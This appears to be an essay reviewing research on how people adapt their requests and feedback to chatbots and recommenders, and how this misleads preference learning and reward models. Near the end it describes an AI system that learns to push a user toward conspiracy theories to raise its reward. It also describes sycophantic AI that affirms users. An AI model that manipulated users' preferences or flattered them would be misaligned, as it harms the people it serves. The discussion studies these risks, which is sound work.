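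Zhang and Yu's finding that messages to chatbots were just as informative doesn't rule out substitution, because Claude scored each message without knowing what the customer wanted. A customer whose birthday present arrives a week late might ask a human agent for compensation but ask a chatbot only why the parcel was late. The second message would score well because it is clear and informative, even though the customer has asked for less than they want.

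The same chats could offer a better test. If customers often asked human agents for compensation but rarely asked chatbots, that would suggest substitution. It wouldn't prove it, because a company may send complaints to its human staff and simple questions to its chatbot.

Hicke and Tomlinson did find a change in what people asked for. As a person kept using Copilot, the number of different purposes and topics they brought to it fell by roughly 10–30%. The range could have fallen because people tried many things, decided that Copilot was bad at some of them and stopped asking. It could also have fallen because people experimented out of curiosity at first, then used Copilot only for the few jobs they needed done. On WildChat, light and moderate users widened their range instead.

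Copilot users as a group moved towards more demanding requests. Between April and September 2024, simple look-ups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6% to 12%. Again, most of the change came from new users. Earlier users may have had no writing they wanted help with, or they may have decided early on what Copilot was for and not reconsidered.

Comparing requests to chatbots with requests to people won't settle the matter either, because people also hold back from other people. Some students in the study by Vu and colleagues felt under pressure not to make mistakes or ask too many questions with the "human" tutor. Such a student might ask the AI what a loop is but ask the human something that sounds cleverer, and the request to the AI would be closer to what the student wants. To tell which request leaves something out, researchers would need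 to ask people what they want help with before telling them who or what will answer.

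## Do people's feedback and standards change as well?

A person who asks a chatbot for less than they want can still show disappointment with the answer. If the person with the ailing parent gives a thumbs-down to a list of pros and cons, the developer at least learns that something was missing. Feedback could therefore make up for some of what requests leave out, but only if people judge a machine's answers as they would a person's. Some people instead use feedback to steer the system, and others may come to expect less from it without noticing.

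### Steering a music player

To test whether people strategize, Cen and colleagues built a music player similar to Spotify and recruited 750 people to use it, of whom 657 were included in the analysis. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose every song at random, so nothing people did affected which songs it chose.

The researchers varied only what they told people. They told half that the player would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest got no new information.

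People who thought likes and dislikes counted more used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time counted more. (The paper's abstract gives a ratio of 1.9, but these averages give about 1.8.) People with no new information were roughly halfway between. People who expected recommendations also liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

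People in an experiment may do what they think the researchers want, a problem known as *experimenter demand*. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain their results. Each person heard only one account of the study's purpose, so people who expected recommendations couldn't tell that others didn't, and the researchers gave no hint about how to behave. People also changed behaviour that the researchers hadn't mentioned. Those who heard about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes, and those who expected recommendations clicked more on the player's other controls. The promise of recommendations also led people under 35 to skip many more songs quickly, but it hardly changed how often older people did so.

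The effect of promising recommendations is the hardest to explain by experimenter demand. The drop in likes is easier to explain that way, because someone who hears that listening time now matters more could conclude that the researchers care less about likes. Oddly, the description of the algorithm had no measurably larger effect on people who expected recommendations, even though they had the most to gain from steering it. Cen and colleagues suggest that people already believe likes are the best way to influence a music app, so they use more of them whenever they expect recommendations.

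People who use the like button more may still be using it accurately. Someone who usually enjoys songs without pressing anything might start pressing like on the ones they enjoy, which gives the algorithm more evidence of their real taste. The experiment has no separate record of which songs people enjoyed, so it can't show whether the extra likes were for songs they enjoyed or for ones they didn't.

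A follow-up survey gives better evidence of misleading feedback. One participant wrote "I hated that Blink 182 song" but had given it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Others kept several YouTube accounts, used private browsing, or tried to stop friends from searching for things on their phone. About 47% of participants reported strategizing outside the study, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough. The question gave examples of strategizing, which may have prompted people to say yes. The researchers also had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategizing had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

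A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer may have no visible effect on the user's next conversation, so chatbot users probably have less to gain from acting strategically than music listeners do. But people also change their behaviour to train machines they don't expect to encounter again.

### Paying to make a machine fair

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split $10. Both get their shares if the other player accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

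Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half supposedly from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told one group that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than a control group. They may have hoped to get better offers later, so a second experiment added a group training an AI that only other participants would face. This group also rejected more low offers than the control group, and did not differ significantly from people training an AI they would face themselves.

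Rejecting an offer cost participants little, because they received only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents, and Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher. Participants may also have trained the AI well for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. The training groups, unlike the control group, also saw a picture of a webcam on the screen as a reminder. The picture could have made them feel watched, and that alone might have led them to reject unfair offers.

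Participants changed their choices when they knew they were training a machine, but they responded to offers from the AI much as they did to offers from people. The researchers suggest that the plain icons they used for both kinds of partner may have been too impersonal to produce the differences that some earlier studies found.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their choices to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited people to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour. The researchers interpret this as a habit, though people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices.

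According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggests that participants may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking much about the future.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes an experiment in which careful calculation and intuition would lead to different choices. An AI would learn from participants' responses whether to accept offers to split money, and in a later session the participants or other people would make offers to it. If the AI had learned to accept low offers, the person making them could keep more of the money. Participants who wanted to earn as much as possible should therefore have accepted low offers, both for the money now and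 to train a more compliant AI. Participants instead rejected unfair offers, and the researchers conclude that people lean towards intuition when they train AI. This is plausible, but someone who had thought carefully and wanted machines to insist on fairness would also have rejected those offers.

People in these studies shifted their behaviour towards their ideals rather than towards what they think a machine can understand. In the ultimatum game, they held out for more than they otherwise would have, whereas substitution means settling for less. An AI trained on their choices would overestimate how much money people give up for fairness when they aren't training an AI. That's a problem if the developer wants to predict everyday behaviour, but perhaps not if the developer wants to know how people think an AI should behave.

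Something similar could happen when contractors compare chatbot answers, since they know they are helping to train an AI. They might choose a balanced, principled answer they would find tiresome at home. The ultimatum game can't show whether they do, because its players only accept or reject money.

### When people think an AI has predicted their choice

People may also choose differently because they think a machine already knows what they will do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 people, based on a puzzle called Newcomb's paradox. In the main version, participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. The researchers told participants an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would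 take both.

Once the money is in the boxes, taking both always earns $1 more than taking only Box B. But someone who believes the AI can predict them may leave the $1 in Box A, thinking that a person who takes only Box B will find it full. No real AI predicted people's choices in either study. In the first, 41% of people left the $1 when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had decided what was in Box B. In the second, larger study, between 42% and 45% left it with the AI, compared with 15% with a random process.

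Participants rarely said they chose an option because they preferred it, so Naito and Shirado think the AI changed how people reasoned rather than what they wanted. But someone who saw only the choices, and didn't know what people believed about the AI, might conclude that many people don't want a free dollar. In written scenarios such as a job interview, predictions by human experts also affected people's choices, somewhat more than predictions by an AI did.

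### Standards that change while people grade

People may also give different feedback because they have changed their minds about what a good answer is. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this *criteria drift*. They watched nine people with experience building products on language models use a tool for checking a model's output. In the standard task, the model picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other named things from a tweet and described each one. Participants rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down and wrote criteria that the tool could turn into automatic checks.

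Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they also worked some of these out as they graded. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistake they hadn't expected. Five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. Two of them, for example, first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

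Another participant wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers, but then noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Someone else twice gave a thumbs-down to an answer they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. A developer who trained a model on those grades would be using a standard the grader had already abandoned.

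The study was small and short, and it had no human-written answers for comparison. Shankar and colleagues note that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they see what mistakes students make. Criteria drift may therefore happen whenever people judge unfamiliar work, whoever produced it. The relaxed rule about proper nouns looks most like a lower standard for a machine, but those two participants may have decided that their first rule was too strict.

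Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle down even if they graded for a long time, because the criteria depended on the answers people saw, and a new model would produce different answers. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing a model's output. It raises the question of how much of this is a real change in standards and how much is a reaction to the particular answers. If several people revise their criteria in the same way, they may just have noticed the same mistakes.

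*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how people's judgements of chatbot answers shifted over several rounds. The evaluators had different ideas of what was good enough, and they relied on easily visible features such as an answer's length and number of references. They also wanted more explanation than the question had asked for, so these evaluators, at least, had not learned to settle for minimal answers.

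### Rating the same idea twice

Researchers can measure changes in people's standards by asking them to judge the same thing more than once. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in their own fields. Each person rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. Typically about three weeks later, they rated six more AI-generated ideas and the same idea from the paper, which they hadn't known they would see again.

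People's two ratings of the repeated idea agreed only moderately (0.59 on a scale where 1 means identical ratings). The average rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but this could easily have been chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01. An individual's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident the change wasn't just noise.

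The researchers also adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first round of ratings and used it to select the ideas for the second. People rated the new AI-generated ideas 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but they also rated the unchanged idea higher than before. When the researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea, there was no improvement, and the difference was −0.16 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scientists' standards drifted, but ordinary inconsistency could explain their results about as well. The correction is also imprecise because it relies on a single repeated idea per person. The corrected 95% confidence interval still included a real improvement of up to 0.45 points.

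The study suggests that the changes in standards that would matter most for a reward model are changes in the relative importance people give to different qualities. The researchers found no significant change of this kind for qualities such as originality and clarity. Someone who becomes more generous to every chatbot answer will give more thumbs-ups but will still prefer the same answer in a comparison. But someone who starts to care less about depth and more about tidy formatting will choose different answers, and a reward model trained on those choices will learn different scores.

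### Do people come to want less?

People with an *adaptive preference* have come to want less because less seems available, whereas in substitution they still want more than they ask for. The philosopher Jon Elster compared adaptive preferences to Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people living in poverty or facing discrimination may say they are satisfied because they have learned to expect little. Sen and Nussbaum therefore thought satisfaction was a poor measure of how well someone's life was going, and looked instead at what people were able to do and be.

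*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies this idea to AI and argues that most alignment methods don't adequately account for how preferences change. For example, after getting several general lists from a chatbot, the person with the ailing parent might decide that they never wanted a computer's opinion about their father. This could be sour grapes or a considered view about what machines should advise on. In either case, a thumbs-up for the next general list would be sincere. If the person still wanted help with the decision but thought the list was a good answer for a chatbot, only their expectations would have dropped.

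To show that chatbot users have adaptive preferences, researchers would need to know what people wanted before they got used to a system. They could ask people facing a hard decision what help they would like, then randomly assign them a limited assistant or a more capable one for several months. Afterwards, they could offer everyone a choice of help, including kinds the limited assistant never gave. If users of the limited assistant now cared less about those kinds, even from a human adviser, they would have come to want less. If they still wanted such help from a person but didn't think to ask a chatbot for it, only their expectations would have changed.

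The researchers would also need to rule out ordinary learning. They could let users of the limited assistant try the capable one for a while. If the users' earlier wants returned, that would suggest the wants had faded because they seemed out of reach. If the users still preferred a short list, they may just have learned what they like.

As of 2026, nobody seems to have run such a study. Zhang and colleagues came close in one respect, finding that people rated the published idea slightly higher after seeing AI-generated ideas, which they generally rated much lower. This would happen if the weak AI-generated ideas had lowered their standards, but the rise wasn't statistically significant, and no comparison group rated the published idea twice without seeing AI-generated ones. The narrower range of requests that Hicke and Tomlinson found among Copilot users would also fit users wanting fewer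 kinds of things, but Copilot's logs don't show what those users wanted.

In a 2026 working paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied sycophantic AI, which readily affirms what users think. Over three weeks, users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between styles of answer, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. These people may have come to want more of what an AI can easily supply, but data on advice-seeking and satisfaction don't show whether they have stopped wanting things it can't give.

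### Mistake or ordinary learning?

If people do lower their standards for a machine, they may just be learning what it can do. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper about how people and AI agents adjust to each other, describes adaptation as how people get better at understanding and working with a system. In its example, someone thinks a travel agent program knows their preferences after several successful bookings. If they're wrong, the program can correct them with a message that their choice of airport applied only to that trip and wasn't saved. *SPEAR* judges adaptation by whether people's expectations match what the system can do, and doesn't treat it as an improvement in itself.

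*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* also argues that people naturally revise their criteria when they see new evidence, as they do their beliefs, and that a standard that never changed in response to evidence would be worse than one that did. For example, someone may not know that they want a machine's summary of a medical report to separate facts from guesses until they read one that doesn't.

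The opposing view is that people can sincerely approve of something and still be badly served by it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on Sen and Nussbaum to argue that satisfying a preference an AI system has induced is different from helping someone flourish. It considers whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still change their goals. On this view, a thumbs-up from someone who has never had a better option is weak evidence that they are well served.

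*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their interactions with a system. A developer who measures only whether the system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't tell whether it respects its users or has changed what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that a system trained to satisfy people's current preferences could end up shifting or manipulating those preferences.

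The two views address different questions, so they can lead to different judgements of the same change. The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that the strict rule served no purpose, in which case the new rule is the better guide to what they want. Or they may have given up on the strict rule because GPT-3.5 couldn't follow it. They would then have been right about GPT-3.5, but they would still want a better model to follow the strict rule.

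One proposed solution is to assume that a person has stable preferences but doesn't fully know them at first, and to train AI on what the person would prefer if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes this as a partial solution. The approach suits someone who is finding out what they like, but it's less clear what to do when an oppressive or addictive environment has shaped the preference.

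Even an accurate expectation can go out of date. Someone who gave a general list a thumbs-up in 2023, because it was about the best a chatbot could do, may have judged that chatbot correctly. But a developer who used the same thumbs-up to train a much more capable assistant would be training it to meet the person's standard for the old chatbot.

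## When does an adapted request mislead a system that learns preferences?

What a person types depends on what they want and also on their *partner model*, which is what they believe the listener can understand and do. We can write this as a probability:

P(x | w, b)

Here w is the want, b is the partner model and x is the request, so the expression is the chance that somebody with that want and that belief types those words. To get from the request back to the want, a developer has to reverse it using Bayes' rule:

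P(w | x, b) ∝ P(x | w, b) × P(w)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(w) is how common the want is. For simplicity, this version assumes that people with different wants have the same beliefs about the machine.

A developer usually doesn't know b, and so works with P(x | w), which averages over the beliefs people currently hold. A developer who had measured P(x | w) correctly could interpret today's requests well, but the old average would no longer apply once beliefs changed. Reward models are a cruder shortcut that omits the inference altogether.

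### Rewording and substitution in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people who are thinking of moving to another city ask a chatbot about it. Sixty want facts, such as rents and job prospects, and 40 want advice on whether to go.

When people only reword a request, a developer can still work out what they want by learning what the new wording means. For example, of 40 people who want advice, 20 write "should I move nearer to my dad?" and the other 20, used to search engines, write "move closer sick dad advice". A system trained only on full sentences may misread the keywords at first. But nobody who wants facts writes either version, so a developer who has learned what the keywords mean can add the two groups and get 40. The total would still be 40 if everyone switched to keywords next year. The developer does need some examples that connect the keywords to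 what people want, such as follow-up messages. Collecting more keywords without such examples wouldn't help.

Suppose instead that 75% of the 40 people who want advice think a chatbot can only supply facts. These 30 people ask for facts, so the log contains 90 requests for facts and 10 for advice. A developer who knows the 75% rate can calculate how many people wanted advice. The 10 who asked for it are the remaining 25%, so the total is 10/0.25 = 40.

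But the log doesn't contain the rate. It would look the same if only ten people wanted advice and all ten asked for it. A developer who guessed that 50% of those who wanted advice didn't ask for it would conclude that 20 people wanted it, and one who guessed 90% would conclude that all 100 did. Chance also adds error in a group this small. Even if the developer knew the right rate, the number of people asking for advice would typically be between about 7 and 13, so the estimate of how many wanted it would range from 28 to 52. Collecting more requests reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to a wrong rate.

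Even with the correct rate, the developer can recover only the total number of people who wanted advice. Of the 90 people who asked for facts, 30 wanted advice, but their requests don't show which 30. If everyone who wanted advice asked for facts, the developer would have to divide zero by zero, and the log would be compatible with any number of people wanting advice, from none to all 100.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) prove a related result about feedback. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but some evaluators approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video it seemed to be holding it. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat their approval as evidence that grasping the ball is good, rather than hovering in front of it.

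In Lang and Forré's model, an evaluator's score adds up the features they believe are present, each multiplied by how much they value it. A developer who knows those beliefs can often solve for the values, but not if the evaluator believes that two features always vary together. For instance, if someone assumes that longer answers are always more careful, the developer can learn only the combined value they place on length and care. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs precisely, and they propose looking for good enough approximations.

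### How the error can grow or shrink

The split in the log depends on how many people think advice is beyond the chatbot, even if the same 40 people want it throughout:

| Share of advice-seekers who ask for facts | Requests for facts | Requests for advice | Chance that someone asking for facts wants advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 0% |
| 25% | 70 | 30 | 14% |
| 75% | 90 | 10 | 33% |
| 90% | 96 | 4 | 38% |
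| 100% | 100 | 0 | 40% |

Suppose a developer assumes the 90 to 10 split reflects what people want and works mostly on facts. The chatbot's advice stays poor, and the few people who ask for it are disappointed and tell others. If the share of people wanting advice who ask for facts instead then rises to 90%, the split in the next log will be 96 to 4. The developer now has what looks like stronger evidence that hardly anyone wants advice.

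The error could also correct itself. If the chatbot gives good advice to the ten who ask, and they tell their friends, the share of people who want advice but don't ask for it might fall to 25%. The next log would then show 30 requests for advice and 70 other requests. A developer who trained on that log would see much more demand for advice, although people wanted the same things as before.

It's hard to know which is more likely. In the image-generation experiment, people adapted to the more capable DALL-E 3 within about 20 minutes, but they saw a picture after every attempt. Somebody who never asks a chatbot for advice has little chance to find out that its advice has improved.

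A change in beliefs can also mislead a developer who corrects for substitution. Someone still using the old rate of 75% would estimate 16 people from the 4 requests for advice, when the true number is 40, and 120 people out of 100 from the 30 requests. They could tell from the impossible answer that the rate was out of date, but the estimate of 16 looks plausible.

### Who compares the answers

A reward model's scores also depend on who compares the answers. Take the 90 people who asked for facts and suppose that each request gets two answers, one that lists facts and one that helps the person decide. If a share P of judges prefers the facts, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the difference between the two scores:

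r(facts) − r(advice) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If the 90 users judge by what they want, 60 choose the facts and 30 choose the advice. The gap is ln(60/30) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Now suppose outside annotators judge the same answers, seeing only the request and reading it literally. If 95% of them prefer the facts, the gap is ln(95/5) = ln 19, or about 2.94.

Facts score higher in both cases, but the size of the gap affects how the assistant behaves after training. Under the standard penalty for straying from earlier behaviour, ideal training multiplies the model's earlier odds of giving facts rather than the other answer by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, it ends up giving facts 67% of the time with the users' comparisons and 95% of the time with the annotators'. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.5), the figures are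 80% and 99.7%.

The 95% figure is invented, like the others, and annotators who think about why someone might be asking would choose the facts less often. Users' choices may also be less informative than the example assumes, because some of the 30 who wanted advice may choose the facts as a good answer for a chatbot. If half of them do, 75 people choose the facts and 15 the advice, and the gap rises to ln 5, or about 1.61.

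Even when users judge honestly, a system that learns from their choices can serve a minority badly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a Bradley–Terry model learns when there is *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's data, such as a want left out of the request. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to come up, the model ranks answers by *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to the others.

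This rule doesn't account for how much people care. Suppose each of the 60 people who want facts would lose one point by getting advice, while each of the 30 who want advice would lose three points by getting facts. Together they would lose 90 points if everyone got facts and 60 if everyone got advice, but the reward model still scores facts higher because more people chose them. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case with a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

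### When feedback should depend on the machine's limits

People's beliefs about a machine can mislead it, but a rater who ignores what the machine can do may also mislead it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. But if the car will still make mistakes after training, a rater who prefers the cliff road may teach it to take a route where those mistakes could send it over the edge.

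Their model keeps the shape of the Bradley–Terry formula but lets the value of each option depend on the rater's belief b about how well the machine will perform. In simplified notation:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(v_b(y₁) − v_b(y₂))

In their theory, the ideal belief is an accurate one about the best the machine can achieve after training. They tested this in a simulation where an agent crossed a small grid with cliffs and sometimes slipped, meaning it moved at random. An agent that slipped half the time scored −7.36 on average when trained on preferences that assumed the right amount of slipping, and −8.45 when they assumed it never slipped. An agent that never slipped scored 7.92 with the correct assumption and 3.47 with the assumption that it slipped half the time. But an agent that slipped 10% of the time did better with preferences that assumed no slipping than with preferences that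 assumed the right amount.

Dandekar and colleagues also showed some people a video of the car driving well and others a video of it crashing, then showed both groups pairs of driving videos. Those who had seen it crash leaned more towards cautious driving than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The difference was small, each group had 46 people, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video. The researchers analysed only the answers people gave with extreme confidence. This is modest evidence that raters' beliefs about a machine affect their choices, and it comes from cars, where a mistake has obvious consequences.

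The theory suggests that someone who prefers facts to advice from a chatbot because its advice is unreliable may be giving useful feedback, since a chatbot that can't advise well perhaps shouldn't give advice. Like the thumbs-up from 2023, that feedback goes out of date once the model improves.

### People who try to teach the machine

People may also adapt to be easier to understand, which can give a system more information than unadapted behaviour would. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, consider a robot that watches a person walk to a goal to learn whether it may walk on the grass. The robot already knows that the pavement is allowed. If grass is allowed too, a *literal* person, who is just trying to reach the goal, is equally likely to take either route. A *pedagogic* person, who is also trying to teach the robot, crosses the grass to show that it's allowed.

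Suppose a robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one in three. If it assumes the person is teaching, it rules that possibility out, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. A robot that takes a teacher to be literal learns less than it could have. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher may leave the robot certain of something false.

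Milli and Dragan prove that the second error is never the cheaper one in any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff. Write U(human, robot) for that payoff:

U(teaching, teaching) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching)

The proof has three steps. First, a teaching robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching human, so replacing it with a literal robot can't help. Second, a teaching human adapts to the literal robot, so they do at least as well with it as a literal human does. Third, the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a teaching robot can't help either. Each step allows for ties, so the proof doesn't show that wrongly assuming a teaching human always gives worse results than wrongly assuming a literal one.

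They then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some people were only trying to score well, while others knew that a learner would see their route. The robot had to infer from the routes which colours were safe. A literal robot assumed that people were only trying to score well, and a teaching robot assumed that they were trying to teach. As the theory predicts, the teaching robot did worse with people who were only trying to score well than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the teaching robot even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

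Part of the reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model better described only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the teaching robot's accuracy fell only to about 90%, a drop too small to explain the result.

Making the robot's model of people more accurate may not help either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still infer goals worse. We can recast their nine invented observations as requests. Three people want advice, and one of them asks vaguely. Six want facts, and two of them ask vaguely. The rest ask clearly. An accurate model estimates that a third of each group is vague. If it also assumes that the two wants are equally common, it gives a vague request an even chance of being about facts. A worse model makes the same assumption and has the right estimate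 for advice, but it estimates that two thirds of the people who want facts are vague. It therefore gives a vague request a two-thirds chance of being about facts, which is correct because its mistake about wording cancels its mistake about how common each want is. A developer should check for both mistakes.

A chatbot that treated people as teachers would draw conclusions from what they leave out. If it assumed that users always mention whatever matters, it would take "pros cons moving cities" as evidence that no parent was involved. A chatbot that read the request literally would leave that question open. But neither kind of person in Milli and Dragan's theory limits their requests to what they think the robot can do, so the result doesn't show that it's safe to take a substituted request literally.

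A system could try to infer what the speaker believes instead of choosing one assumption. In *How to talk so AI will learn* by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), 99 people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. They could give an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick, or a description, such as how valuable spotted mushrooms are. People preferred instructions for tourists who would visit only the patch in front of them, and descriptions for tourists who would go on to other patches alone. The guide's choice was therefore a clue to how independent they expected the tourist to be.

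Sumers and colleagues compared how well several simulated listeners would choose in future patches. A literal listener earned an average of 0.79 points. A listener that inferred both the speaker's values and how far ahead the speaker was thinking earned 0.94, slightly more than one that was given the tourist's true itinerary (0.93). Listeners that always assumed a short or a long trip did worse. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, also infer a speaker's values by modelling why they chose their words.

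This is encouraging because the listener didn't need to know the speaker's belief in advance. The speaker's choice between an instruction and a description revealed it. But the guides picked from menus and had no reason to hide what they valued. A person who asks a chatbot for facts because they doubt it can advise them may use exactly the same words as someone who wants facts.

### Users who steer an algorithm

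Strategizing can resemble teaching, as when people use the like button to show a music app what to play. The game-theoretic model by Cen and colleagues includes an example with films, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and a viewer likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. The service can describe a viewer only as liking horror, liking comedy, or liking anything.

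If the viewer clicks on every film they like, the platform infers that they like anything and recommends equal amounts of horror and comedy, and the viewer likes half of the recommendations. If they instead ignore the two comedies they like, the platform infers that they like horror, and they like 80% of what it recommends. The platform earns money from clicks, so it gains too. Cen and colleagues prove that when the user and the platform have the same interests and the algorithm stays fixed, strategizing never leaves the platform worse off.

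But the log now shows a viewer who never clicks on comedies. Suppose the service considers a new algorithm that recommends fewer toxic films, which include many of the horror films this viewer likes. The service predicts from the log that it will lose clicks. But the viewer might start clicking on comedies once avoiding them no longer brings enough horror recommendations to be worthwhile. Cen and colleagues prove that there are cases in which a platform expects to lose money from such a change but would actually profit.

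A small change to the algorithm can cause a large error, even if the platform can describe almost any pattern of behaviour. Adding a more accurate description of users can also backfire. The viewer in the example benefits because the service wrongly classifies them as a pure horror fan. If the service added a category that fitted their clicks more closely but came with worse recommendations, they would have to distort their behaviour further to get what they want.

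These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur. They also assume that users know exactly how the algorithm works. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues shows that people respond to what they hear about an algorithm, but it doesn't show how wrong a real platform's predictions would be.

The proposed remedy is to give people no reason to strategize. Cen and colleagues call a platform *κ-trustworthy* if users gain nothing by strategizing and someone who responds to each item according to their own preferences gets a long-run payoff of at least κ. The minimum payoff matters because a service that recommended only videos everyone hates would also leave users with nothing to gain from strategizing.

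The paper suggests letting users choose between several algorithms and making it easy to give feedback. Someone who sometimes wants junk and sometimes wants documentaries could then pick a feed to suit their mood instead of keeping two accounts. Easy feedback would also reveal when the platform has misunderstood someone. The paper proves that when users don't strategize, a sufficiently detailed model can accurately predict the effects of a new algorithm, provided that the algorithm treats similar users similarly.

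This remedy suits people who understand the system and are working around it, but it may help less with those who underestimate the system. Even if a chatbot gave such good advice that nobody had a reason to ask for facts instead, people who didn't know this would still ask for facts. Cen and colleagues explicitly exclude users' perceptions of a platform from their definition.

### When the system changes what people want

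All of these models assume that what people want stays fixed. In the invented example, a log of 96 requests for facts and 4 for advice could mean that 40 people want advice and 90% of them don't ask for it. It could also mean that 40 people once wanted advice and 36 of them no longer want it from a machine, which would be an example of the adaptive preferences discussed earlier. In that case, a developer who adjusted the 4 back up to 40 would be serving a preference that 36 people no longer have.

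Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose wants should count when a system can change them. In their main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but he will want more if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores -100 by his current standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. If training adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, exposing him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. Training rewards whatever leads to higher scores, so the system can learn to expose him without aiming to manipulate him.

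Judging the system by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but not if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer recorded them. The system would then score best by keeping him a conspiracy theorist, even if he later began to change his mind. Collecting new preferences from time to time might not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same. Similarly, in the advice example, new data can correct the developer's mistake if people still want advice and find out that they can get it, but not if they have come to want only facts.

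A developer could also train the system to optimise only for immediate rewards, so that it gains nothing from changing what Bob will want later. This removes some harmful incentives but creates others. For instance, a system that ignores later rewards will favour clickbait, which gets clicks today but reduces trust over time.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. One of their own proposals lets the system influence a person only if every version of that person, before and after the change, would be at least as well off by their own standards as with a system that did nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. The rule could be just as restrictive for a chatbot that encouraged people to bring it harder questions, if some of them would come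 to dislike relying on a machine and others being without one.

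## How much of this reaches the data that trains later models?

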